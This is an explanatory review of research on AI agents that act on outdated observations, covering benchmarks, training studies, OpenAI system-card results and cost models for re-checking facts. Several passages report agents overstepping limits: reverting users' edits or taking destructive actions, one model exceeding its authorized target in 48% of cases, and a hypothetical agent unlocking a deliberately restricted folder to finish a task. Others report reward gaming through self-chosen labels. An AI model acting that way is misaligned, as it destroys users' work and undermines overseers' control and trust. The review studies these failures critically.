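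Kadu and colleagues don't know exactly why displaying the location worked so well. It puts the new location beside a draft booking that names the old one, and it saves the agent a trip to another page. An earlier, exploratory round of tests suggests the reminder itself wasn't needed. In that round, the page showed the current location in a plain table, without words such as "changed" or "check". Opus 5 succeeded in all ten bookings with the table and in none without it. In 24 runs without the table, using Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, no agent returned to the page of locations after the change. These figures are weaker evidence than the later ones because the team had not yet tightened its rules for counting runs.

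### An insurance limit that changes before approval

In the second task, the agent works as an insurance claims adjuster and approves a payment. The correct amount is

approved amount = min(amount claimed − deductible, current policy limit).

The agent reads the limit on a policy page, and the limit changes when the agent starts the approval. In one case, the claim is worth 2,054.58 after the deductible, and the limit drops from 1,925 to 725. The correct payment is therefore 725, but Sonnet 5 approved 1,925.

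Kadu and colleagues ran ten claims with each of three models, once with nothing extra at the approval step and once with the current policy record shown. The record shows the limit but not the answer, so the agent still has to work out the smaller of the two amounts.

| Model | Correct with nothing extra | Correct with the policy displayed | Reopened the policy with nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|
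| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Re-checking the policy explains the differences in the first column. Opus 5 reopened the policy and approved the right amount every time. Sonnet 5 reopened it once and approved the right amount only that time.

Displaying the policy helped more than the second column shows. With the policy displayed, none of the 30 runs ended in a wrong payment, compared with 18 of 30 without it. Sonnet 5's one failure had the right amount but a badly formatted final report. In Gemini's five failures, it used up its 40 actions without approving anything, which left half of its claims unfinished.

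The display also led Sonnet 5 to re-check the policy page in eight of the ten runs where the approval step showed the current record. Seeing a limit that differed from its own figure may have given it a reason to look again.

### Why Opus 5 re-checked in one task and not the other

Only the instruction for the insurance claim gives the agent a reason to expect a change. In it, Kadu and colleagues told the agent to use the policy limit "as it stands when you approve" and added that an approval can't be changed after submission. For the clinic booking, they told it only that a page on the website lists where each session runs.

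Sonnet 5 and Gemini received the same insurance instruction and almost never reopened the policy, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. It's plausible that the wording made re-checking part of the job and that only Opus 5 treated it that way. Nobody has tested this by adding the same phrase to the clinic task. The tasks also differ in more than wording, since the clinic booking involves a mailbox and a calendar and takes more steps.

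The difference also makes the 0 of 16 result easier to excuse than the insurance failures. The user had given no hint that a clinic might move, and Kadu and colleagues don't count failing to revisit the page as disobeying an instruction. In the insurance failures, the user had specified which limit to use, and the agent used an older one.

### What the small samples can support

Each comparison rests on 10 or 16 tasks, so the statistics need some care. Kadu and colleagues used a sign test, which considers only the tasks where exactly one of two conditions succeeded. In the clinic test, 13 tasks succeeded only when the agent saw the current location, and none succeeded only with the reminder and link. If the two conditions were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.00024.

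The reminder helped in two tasks that had failed without it and hurt in none (p = 0.5). This is far too little evidence to show whether the reminder works.

The study included twelve such tests, and the more tests a team runs, the more likely at least one is to look convincing by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest probability by the number of tests, the second smallest by one fewer, and so on. The most relevant corrected results follow.

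| Comparison | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Opus 5: current location against reminder and link | 0.00024 | 0.0029 |
| Clinic, Opus 5: reminder and link against nothing extra | 0.5 | 1 |
| Insurance, Sonnet 5: policy displayed against nothing extra | 0.0078 | 0.078 |

After correction for twelve tests, the clinic result for displaying the location is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, while Sonnet 5's gain in the insurance task narrowly misses it. Five of the twelve tests produced no usable result because the team didn't finish or didn't start the runs, but they still count towards the correction. Sonnet 5's corrected p-value would be about 0.04 if only the seven completed tests counted, or if the badly formatted report counted as a success. Either adjustment would mean changing the rules after seeing the results, which corrections of this kind are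 meant to discourage. Sonnet 5 probably did benefit from seeing the policy, but repeating the test with new claims would be a better way to find out than adjusting the calculation.

Gemini improved on five tasks and got worse on none, which gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five tasks. Kadu and colleagues added the Gemini test later and left it out of the correction.

The percentages also don't measure how often agents make mistakes in real offices. Both tasks take place in the same simulated workplace, the team ran each task once per condition, and the change always came between the agent's first look and its final action. The percentages show what Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 tend to do when a change comes at the worst moment.

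### When the environment differs from the start

In the clinic and insurance tasks, a wrong action produces no error. The booking goes through, and the agent sees no sign of a problem unless it looks for one. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave when the environment does give them evidence that an assumption is wrong.

From the start, the environments in these tests differ from what an agent would normally expect. They do not change midway, and nobody tells the agent about the difference. For example, an agent may assume that it can save files in `/workspace`, but in the altered version the folder is read-only. The agent never observed the folder in its usual state, so it is relying on a mistaken assumption rather than an outdated observation. The tests are still relevant because, once the evidence arrives, the agent has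 to respond much as it would after a silent change: recognize that the environment isn't as it supposed, work out why, and revise its plan.

Singh and colleagues built the tests, which they also used to train models, with an automated system called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). It starts from ordinary command-line tasks and works in four stages:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
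2. A model reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable folder or an installed program.
3. AGNI alters the environment so that one of these assumptions fails. The instruction and the automatic grader stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once by adapting to the change.

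The last stage matters because an arbitrary change might not affect the task or might make it impossible. Singh and colleagues also checked that the changes affected models other than GPT-5.5. Agents encountered the altered part of the environment in more than 90% of runs, and at most 2.7% of runs succeeded without encountering it.

Seven models attempted each original and altered task five times. The table gives their average success rates.

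| Test set | Task pairs | Original environment | Altered environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three sets. AGNI discards any change that leaves the original solution working, so the size of the drop depends partly on how the tasks were selected. Comparing the models is more informative. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini completed more of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (94.5% against 89.4%) but fewer of the altered ones (61.9% against 74.2%). A high score in a familiar environment is therefore a poor guide to which model will do better in an unfamiliar one.

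AGNI kept only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, which gives GPT-5.5 an advantage over the other models. Even so, its success rate on Endless Terminals fell from 97.0% to 74.5%.

### Recognizing a change and knowing what to do

To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues added a description of what was different, but not how to deal with it, to the agent's instruction. On Endless Terminals, this recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models.

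The description helps an agent notice the change, but it also identifies the cause, and it arrives before the agent has committed to a plan or used any actions. An agent without it may see an error and realize that something is wrong, but still not know what. The benefit of the description therefore doesn't show that agents fail mainly because they don't notice.

To separate these steps, Singh and colleagues had a model based on GPT-5.5 read each run turn by turn and label how far the agent got. The results on the altered Endless Terminals tasks show the step at which GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 begin to differ.

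| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed its cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change equally often. After recognizing it, GPT-5.5 nearly always found the cause and revised its plan, while Grok-4.20 did so in fewer than three out of five runs. The models that adapted poorly tended to retry an approach that had just failed. When a task became harder, they added less than one turn on average, while the models that adapted well added 1.4 to 2.2.

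The labels come from a model related to GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, so they may favour GPT-5.5's way of writing. An agent that writes "the folder is read-only" is also easier to credit with a diagnosis than one that saves the file elsewhere without comment. But the automatic grader doesn't use these labels, and its results show an even larger difference in completed tasks.

The high recognition rates don't show that agents notice silent changes in general. An agent that tries to save a file to a read-only folder gets an error message, but in the clinic task, the website accepts a booking for the old location without showing an error.

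More reasoning helped some models. Increasing GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high raised its success rate on the altered Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. The same change raised the rate for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 22.2% to 35.3%, but the model also did better on the original tasks, so the gap between its original and altered results hardly shrank. Moonshot's Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

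### Useful information that agents pass over

In the April 2026 study of planted solutions, Engländer tested inattention more directly. The solution appeared in the output of a command that the agent ran for another reason. No error pointed to it, and the agent could continue without it. Engländer calls the missing ability "environmental curiosity", meaning the ability to recognize and investigate something relevant that one wasn't looking for.

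Besides AppWorld, the study covered Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software. In both, Engländer put the full solution in the agent's working folder as a file called `solution.sh`. The ranges below cover three models: GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs that saw the solution | Runs that opened or used it | Share of those that saw it |
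|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 46–64% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 11–18% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 0.3–7% |

Engländer concludes that agents mostly ignore what they discover. This fits the results on SWE-Bench Verified and AppWorld well, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it. Those agents had also been told to investigate every file they found. With a plainer instruction, GPT-OSS-120B opened or used the solution in 23% of all runs instead of 37%.

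Engländer had a language model read the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it, to check whether they had deliberately declined it. The model found no run in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent preferred to do the work itself. On SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% of these runs contained no mention of the solution. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, but these figures make deliberate refusal an unlikely explanation for most cases.

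Giving the file a more explicit name didn't help either. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-OSS-120B opened the solution in 7% of runs when the file was called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`, slightly less often than when it was called `SOLUTION.md`.

The agent's tools made more of a difference. When Engländer gave GPT-OSS-120B a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line, its use of the planted solution on SWE-Bench Verified fell from 17.4% of runs to 11.3%, although it completed more tasks. Engländer suggests that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, while an agent without one has to look through the files first. More reasoning had the opposite effect on Terminal-Bench, where the share of runs that used the solution after seeing it rose from 18% at low effort to 46% at high effort.

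A well-timed prompt also helped. When the solution first appeared on screen, Engländer inserted a message to ask GPT-OSS-120B whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The model's use of the solution rose from 37% to 53% of runs. The message probably helped partly because it concerned information the model had already received, unlike the clinic reminder or the warning that failed to make Jiang and colleagues' web agent safe. The models and tasks also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

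These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more attentive. A planted solution is also unusual, so the results are better evidence of how agents respond to unexpected information in general than of how they respond to a changed price or address.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for a related failure, in which an agent's actions contradict its instructions, its own history or what is on the screen. The benchmark freezes a run just before a decision and gives each model the same snapshot. The snapshot includes the evidence, so a wrong action can't result from failing to look. However, the model also had no chance to re-check earlier in the run. AdaExploreBench lets agents explore for themselves, so it distinguishes less clearly between failing to look and failing to use the evidence.

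### Would a person have noticed?

Research on human attention gives little support to the idea that people notice changes easily in general. But people do notice many changes that agents miss, such as an advertisement that slides across the page as they watch, so these failures look careless by human standards.

In *To See or Not to See* (1997), Rensink, O'Regan and Clark showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, in which an object had moved, disappeared or changed colour. When a blank screen appeared for less than a tenth of a second between the two, people often needed several seconds to find the difference, even though they knew there was one. Without the blank, they found it in about a second. A sudden change normally produces a flicker of movement that draws attention, and the blank hides that flicker. Psychologists call this failure change blindness.

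An agent that works from screenshots never sees the flicker when a page changes, because it receives only still images. A person who watches the page continuously has an advantage, but loses it by looking away or switching to another window.

People can miss large changes even in the middle of a conversation. In an experiment by Simons and Levin (1998), a stranger stopped pedestrians on a university campus to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed. Levin and colleagues (2000) described experiments of this kind to other people and asked whether they would have noticed. Far more said yes than had noticed in the original experiments, so people overestimate their ability to notice such changes.

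Studies of clickjacking come closer to the agent's situation. In a clickjacking attack, a website tricks visitors into clicking something they didn't intend to. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, tested several attacks and defences on 2,064 people recruited online. The attacks succeeded against 43% to 98% of those exposed to them. In one attack, a page asked visitors to double-click a button. After the first click, it placed a permission window under the pointer, so the second click landed on "Allow". This worked on 47% of people.

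The researchers designed these attacks to exploit haste and distraction. The most successful one used a fast clicking game and a fake mouse pointer, so the rates don't describe ordinary browsing. They do show that people also have a gap, because a person needs a few hundred milliseconds to react to something new on the screen. An attacker who changes the screen in that time can redirect the click. A web agent's gap is many times longer, so accidental changes can happen during it as well as carefully timed ones.

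In the clinic task, a person watching the screen wouldn't see the change, because the location changes in the website's records while the form on the screen stays the same. A human receptionist who had written down the old location a minute earlier might well book it too. Kadu and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows how many would have. An experienced receptionist might do better by knowing that sessions at this clinic often move, and so knowing when to look again.

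Huang and colleagues defended against the double-click attack by having the browser ignore clicks on a newly displayed sensitive button until the user had time to see it, so their defense didn't rely on people paying closer attention either.

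## Can models be trained to notice changes and report them?

Training can help models cope better with a changed environment. It has also made coding agents less likely to undo a user's edits, and in one study it taught a small model to tell the user when a task had become impossible. It is much less clear whether models can learn to mention a change they can work around, because none of this training rewarded them for doing so.

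### Practice in altered environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts with the highest rewards.

Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find out whether practice helps with AGNI's altered tasks, in which an assumption behind the usual solution fails. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on three sets of command-line tasks. Each set had 8,000 entries:

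- In the ordinary set, all 8,000 tasks kept their original environments.
- In the unpaired set, 4,000 tasks kept their original environments and a different 4,000 had altered ones, so the model never met the same task in both forms.
- In the paired set, the model practised the same 4,000 tasks in both forms.

They then tested the trained models on 140 new tasks, again in both forms.

| Training | Success in familiar environments | Success in altered environments |
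|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary set | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Unpaired set | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Paired set | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Paired set, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training raised the model's success rates in both familiar and altered environments but did not make it more adaptable. It succeeded about a fifth as often in altered environments as in familiar ones, both before and after training. When training included altered tasks, that ratio rose to about half, with almost no loss on familiar tasks.

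Pairing could help by teaching the model not to infer the environment from the instruction. If a folder is writable in one version of a task and read-only in the other, the model has to check which version it is in. But the evidence is weak. In altered environments, the paired model's success rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than with unpaired training, a difference of fewer than three of the 140 tasks. The paired model also did better in familiar environments, so the gap between its two success rates was slightly larger than with unpaired training.

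Training on ordinary tasks alone can produce a similar improvement with a different training method. All the training in the table used GRPO, a common method. Trained with another method, ECHO, on only ordinary tasks, Qwen3-8B reached 26.3% in altered environments and 68.7% in familiar ones. Its score in altered environments was nearly as high as with unpaired GRPO training, so part of what looks like adaptability may be general skill at command-line work.

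Even the best result in the table, 37.9%, is about half GPT-5.5's score on the same kind of test. Singh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the larger Qwen3-14B, but computing costs limited how many models they could train. Their results don't show whether the same practice would help a model that already adapts well.

### Naming the purpose of each action

For the last row of the table, Singh and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to label each action as it worked with one of five purposes: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. They did this because the models that adapted well in their earlier tests usually diagnosed a change once they had recognized it.

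Adding this instruction to the paired model after training raised its success rate in altered environments from 29.5% to 32.6%. A fresh copy trained with the instruction from the start reached 37.9%. The reward in that training still depended only on whether the run succeeded.

Singh and colleagues then tried three ways of rewarding the labels as well. A scheme built around recovery and verification reached 38.0%, and one built around exploration and completion reached 38.8%, ahead of unrewarded labels by about one task in 140. A third, for what they call diagnosed exploration, lowered the rate to 25.1%, worse than paired training with no labels. The rewards changed how often the model used each label but rarely helped it finish more altered tasks.

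A likely reason is that the model chooses the labels itself, so it can earn credit for writing "diagnose" beside an action that diagnoses nothing. Rewarding agents for reporting changes would create the same problem, since a model rewarded for every warning can learn to write warnings without looking for changes.

### Sparing a user's edits

OpenAI has trained its coding models on a more specific kind of change, edits that the user makes while the model is working. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on one of the models behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits. For example, an agent can reset a project to an earlier state and wipe out the user's work along with its own.

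During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it didn't revert them. This reward concerns how the agent treats an edit more than whether it notices one. It discourages the agent from restoring a file because it noticed an unfamiliar change and took it for a mistake, but also from resetting the whole project without looking.

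To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A perfect score is 1. Later results appear in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
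| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when retested) | April and July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 |

The rise from 0.66 to 0.90 isn't due to this training alone. The models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI also used written instructions. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI told the model in Codex's command-line program to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra prompts meant to keep them from overwriting data. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without such prompts, so the lower score of Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, doesn't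 necessarily mean that its training was less effective.

The GPT-5.6 card also gives a stricter score, which requires the agent to both preserve the user's data and complete the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 0.44. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol preserved the user's data but failed to complete the task correctly in about 39 of every 100 runs. In those runs, it may have stopped to explain the conflict, given up silently, or written faulty code around the user's edit.

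An agent can also preserve a user's edit without reporting it. Suppose a user renames a function while the agent is writing code that calls it. The agent might use the new name and tell the user, use the new name and say nothing, or overlook the edit and use the old name. All three runs would earn the reward that OpenAI describes, because none of them reverts the edit. The written instructions included a request to discuss conflicts with the user, but OpenAI doesn't describe a reward for following it.

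The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions. These tests cover much more than users' edits, so the result can't be added to the series in the table.

### Learning to say that a task can't be done

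*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark of 227 tasks that involve tools such as booking systems and delivery records. Partway through each task, a change disrupts the agent's plan. In 197 tasks, the agent can still succeed by another route. The other 30 become impossible, and the agent passes only if it recognizes this and tells the user.

In one example from the benchmark's construction, an agent ships insulin to a clinic. After the agent sends a vehicle, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours, so the delivery window ends at 10:00 instead of 17:00. The agent can discover this by requesting the opening hours again. It then has to cancel the first delivery and send the insulin in a faster vehicle.

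Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the general models, passed 35.4% of all tasks. Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring mistakes. Agents kept following the old plan after the change, misjudged why something had stopped working, or adapted without checking that the new plan met the user's needs.

Hui and colleagues used these findings to train Qwen3-4B, a model half the size of the one in the AGNI study. They first trained it to imitate 2,212 example runs, which another model had edited to remove the three mistakes. For example, the other model could replace a blind retry with a diagnosis, or have the agent check the environment again before continuing. They then trained Qwen3-4B further with reinforcement learning.

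| Model | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| After imitating the examples | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.1% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.8% | 52.2% | 35.4% |

The abstract's claim that the trained model outperforms frontier models is true only of some of them. Its overall score is about the same as that of GLM-5.1, a much larger open model, and well below that of Opus 4.6. But on impossible tasks, it scored higher than every other model tested, just ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 63.3%.

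Most of the improvement on impossible tasks came from imitating the examples. Reinforcement learning added 3.3 percentage points, or one task in 30. Cleaning up the examples raised the pass rate on impossible tasks from 47.0% to 61.1% and cut the number of tool calls per task by more than half. This suggests that a developer can teach a model to report a dead end by showing it good reports, without designing a complicated reward.

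The overall score may not reveal whether a model gives up too easily. A model that declared every task impossible would pass 13.2% of them, more than Qwen3-4B did before training. The trained model has learned more than to declare tasks impossible, since its success rate on solvable tasks doubled. But it still fails almost four in five solvable tasks, and the success rates don't show how many of those failures were false claims that the task was impossible.

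### Adapting and reporting earn different rewards

Rewarding an agent for finishing a task teaches it to work around obstacles. Singh and colleagues count any revised strategy that completes the original task as successful adaptation. Their example is a folder that has become read-only. Under their definition, the agent could succeed by restoring write access and then saving the file.

Removing the folder's lock does no harm on a test machine. In an office, an administrator may have locked the folder to protect records during an audit, and the agent would be removing a deliberate restriction. It could have asked the user, saved the file elsewhere or stopped. A grader that checks only the finished file would not reward any of these over removing the lock, and it would count stopping as a failure.

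The folder is unlikely to be an isolated case in AGNI's training data. One of AGNI's four broad kinds of change affects which actions the environment permits. Every altered task that AGNI keeps is solvable, so giving up and reporting the problem never earns the reward. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task by violating operational constraints, and suggest building environments that test whether agents respect limits on access.

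Even agents that notice something is wrong can have trouble telling a restriction from a fault. In one of Hui and colleagues' failed runs, the agent mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical failure and tried to recover from it. An agent with more practice at getting past obstacles might make the same mistake and be better at getting around the restriction.

Models can improve at staying within limits. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions in Astra's card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The test result covers only overreach, so it doesn't show whether Astra told the user what had blocked it.

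OpenAI does train models to ask the user before certain actions. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for following the confirmation policy in OpenAI's test of financial transactions. But the models ask because of the type of action, whether or not anything has changed. If an agent about to buy the plane ticket hadn't checked the fare again, it would ask the user to approve $500 instead of the new price of $700.

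### Rewarding a report only when it is justified

If an agent mentions every change, users may stop reading its messages, just as they may stop reading approval prompts. Training would therefore have to reward reports of changes that matter and penalize reports of changes that don't. As published, none of the three training schemes does both.

Hui and colleagues' scheme comes closest. For a solvable task, the reward is the share of checks that the final state passes:

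reward = (checks passed) / (total checks).

The insulin shipment has five checks, including whether the agent assigned a refrigerated vehicle and whether the clinic received the insulin before the deadline. If the agent passes two checks and then wrongly reports that delivery is impossible, it earns 0.4 instead of 1. For an impossible task, the agent earns 1 if it recognizes the problem and tells the user, and 0 otherwise. Together, these rules discourage the agent from giving up on tasks it could complete and from failing without telling the user.

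They don't cover reports that interrupt the task only briefly or not at all. An agent that delivers the insulin on time earns 1 whether or not it mentions the change of vehicle, and even if it sends the user five messages about changes that didn't affect the delivery. The benchmark contains few opportunities to test this anyway, because Hui and colleagues checked that the main change in every task breaks the original plan. An agent in ordinary use would meet many changes that break nothing.

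A small extension of the reward shows what is missing. Suppose the agent earns an extra amount b for reporting a change that matters and loses an amount c for reporting one that doesn't. Let p be the probability, as far as the agent can judge, that a change matters. Reporting then raises its expected reward if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

If b is 1 and c is 0.25, the agent does best by reporting any change that has more than a 20% chance of mattering. If c is zero, it does best by reporting everything. When only the finished task counts, both are zero, and reporting a change doesn't affect the reward. In practice, the agent would then do better by staying silent if reporting took even a little time or a few extra steps.

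The grader would need information about which changes matter. AGNI already provides half of this by recording which assumption it broke. A developer could pair each altered task with a version containing a harmless change, such as a new file that the task never uses, and penalize the agent for reporting it. The grader would also have to check that the report identifies the actual change, or the agent could earn the reward with a vague warning, much as Qwen3-8B could earn credit for a label.

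Some developers already track needless questions separately. OpenAI, for example, includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviours it measures in simulated ChatGPT traffic. But this measure tests a finished model and covers confirmations in general, so it doesn't show that a model can learn which environmental changes are worth reporting.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar changes?

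A model might learn to handle the kinds of change it was trained on without becoming more attentive in general. The best evidence on this comes from a second OpenAI test, in which an agent has to undo its own work at the end of a long run while leaving the user's work intact, so it must keep track of who changed what. The table compares the results with those of the original test of destructive actions.

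| Model | Original test | Long run: user's work preserved | Long run: agent's work perfectly undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the original test but worse on the long one. Although OpenAI had rewarded it for leaving a user's conflicting edits alone, it still destroyed most of the user's work when the task required undoing changes. The scores rose after OpenAI trained its models on long runs of this kind. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 became much better at undoing its own work, but its score for preserving the user's work hardly changed.

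The long test is harder in several ways, so the model's failure to apply what it learned doesn't fully explain the low score. But the result still shows that a high score for sparing edits in one situation is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another.

In the AGNI study, the gains did extend to tasks from a different collection, TB-Lite. The success rate in altered environments was 5.0% with paired training, compared with 2.7% with ordinary training, or about six successes on 118 tasks instead of about three. AGNI generated the changes in both collections, so the model faced new tasks but not necessarily new kinds of change.

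STT-Arena has the same limitation. Hui and colleagues used the same procedure and the same model to write the training and test tasks, and both sets cover the same nine types of disruption. The trained model may have learned general habits, such as looking again after a failure, or what this procedure's disruptions usually look like.

A more demanding test would leave one kind of change out of the training. For example, a developer could train an agent on moved files, expired bookings and closed routes, then test it on an altered price. The altered price should produce no error message, because in both AGNI and STT-Arena the agent often discovers a change when an action fails. An agent that has learned to respond well to failures could still approve the wrong insurance payment, because every step in that task appears to succeed.

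## When is it worth checking again before acting?

Checking a fact again takes an agent time and money, and some checks stop actions that would have been fine. Another check is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs these drawbacks. That depends on the action as well as on how old the information is.

### A rule for a single check

Suppose an agent is about to act on something it observed earlier. Let

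- p be the chance that a relevant change has happened since then,
- d be the chance that the check detects such a change,
- L be the loss the agent avoids by stopping in time,
- c be the cost of the check,
- f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check stops the agent when nothing relevant has changed, and
- s be the cost of a needless stop.

Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the agent always pays c, still loses L if the check misses a change, and pays s for each false alarm. Its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × s. Comparing the two shows that the check pays when

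p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × s.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a relevant change and the check detects 95% of them. Each check costs 1 cent, and 2% of harmless cases cause a false alarm that costs 50 cents. Including false alarms, a check costs about 2 cents on average. It prevents an expected loss of 95 cents on a $200 purchase but only about half a cent on a $1 purchase, so it is worth running for purchases above about $4.20.

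The loss can be smaller than the purchase price. If the user can cancel the $200 purchase for a $3 fee, the check saves only about 1.4 cents on average, which is less than it costs. False alarms also add to the cost of a check, beyond the price of running it. If a cruder check stopped 20% of harmless purchases, its average cost would rise to about 11 cents and the break-even point to about $23.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for choosing between a cheap check and a more thorough one. The thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the loss prevented by its extra detections. In the $200 example, raising detection from 95% to 99% would save another 4 cents, so it would be worth paying 3 cents more but not 5. Under this rule, a check on the agent's information is also worth less when the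 agent is less reliable, because checking the price doesn't save the purchase if the agent would order the wrong item anyway.

### How the chance of a change grows

If relevant changes arrive at random, T seconds apart on average, the chance of at least one during a gap of t seconds is

p = 1 − e^(−t/T).

For example, suppose a plane fare changes every 20 minutes on average.

| Gap | Chance that the fare has changed |
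|---|---|
| 6.5 seconds (the average Xu measured on a desktop) | 0.5% |
| 1 minute | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 95% |

When little time has passed since an agent checked a fact, doubling that time roughly doubles the chance that the fact has changed. Some facts, such as addresses, last much longer than fares. If people move house every five years on average, an address stored 60 days ago has only about a 3% chance of being out of date. A single expiry time for everything an agent remembers would therefore be too long for fares or too short for addresses.

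Real changes are more frequent at some times than others. Colleagues edit shared documents mostly during working hours, and a shop may change all its prices at midnight. A harness can account for such patterns if it has records of past changes.

The formula fails against an attacker, who can choose when to make the change. An attacker who can see when the agent starts to act needs only enough time between the check and the action to make the change, so the average time between ordinary changes is irrelevant. The chance of a change then depends on whether an attacker is present and whether this action is worth attacking. Attackers will also prefer actions where a change would do more damage, so p tends to be highest where L is highest.

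The detection rate, d, also falls. It drops to zero if an attacker can make the change just after the check, as the second program did in Zheng and colleagues' database tests. The check then uses the same resources but prevents nothing, so the harness needs an atomic operation instead.

### Checking a memory according to what depends on it

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that keep notes between sessions. In its main example, an agent has a shipping address that it stored 60 days ago. The agent may reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so a score based only on its age and source can't distinguish them.

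Their system, AMV-Guard, runs whenever the agent proposes an action that would change something:

1. It identifies the facts the action depends on.
2. It estimates the chance that each fact is wrong, using features such as the memory's age, its source and any conflicting evidence.
3. It calculates which available check, if any, is worth its cost, runs it and updates the estimates. It repeats this until no further check is worthwhile.
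4. It then lets the action proceed or abstains. If a check shows that a required fact is probably wrong, it rejects the action and returns the evidence to the agent so that the agent can replan.

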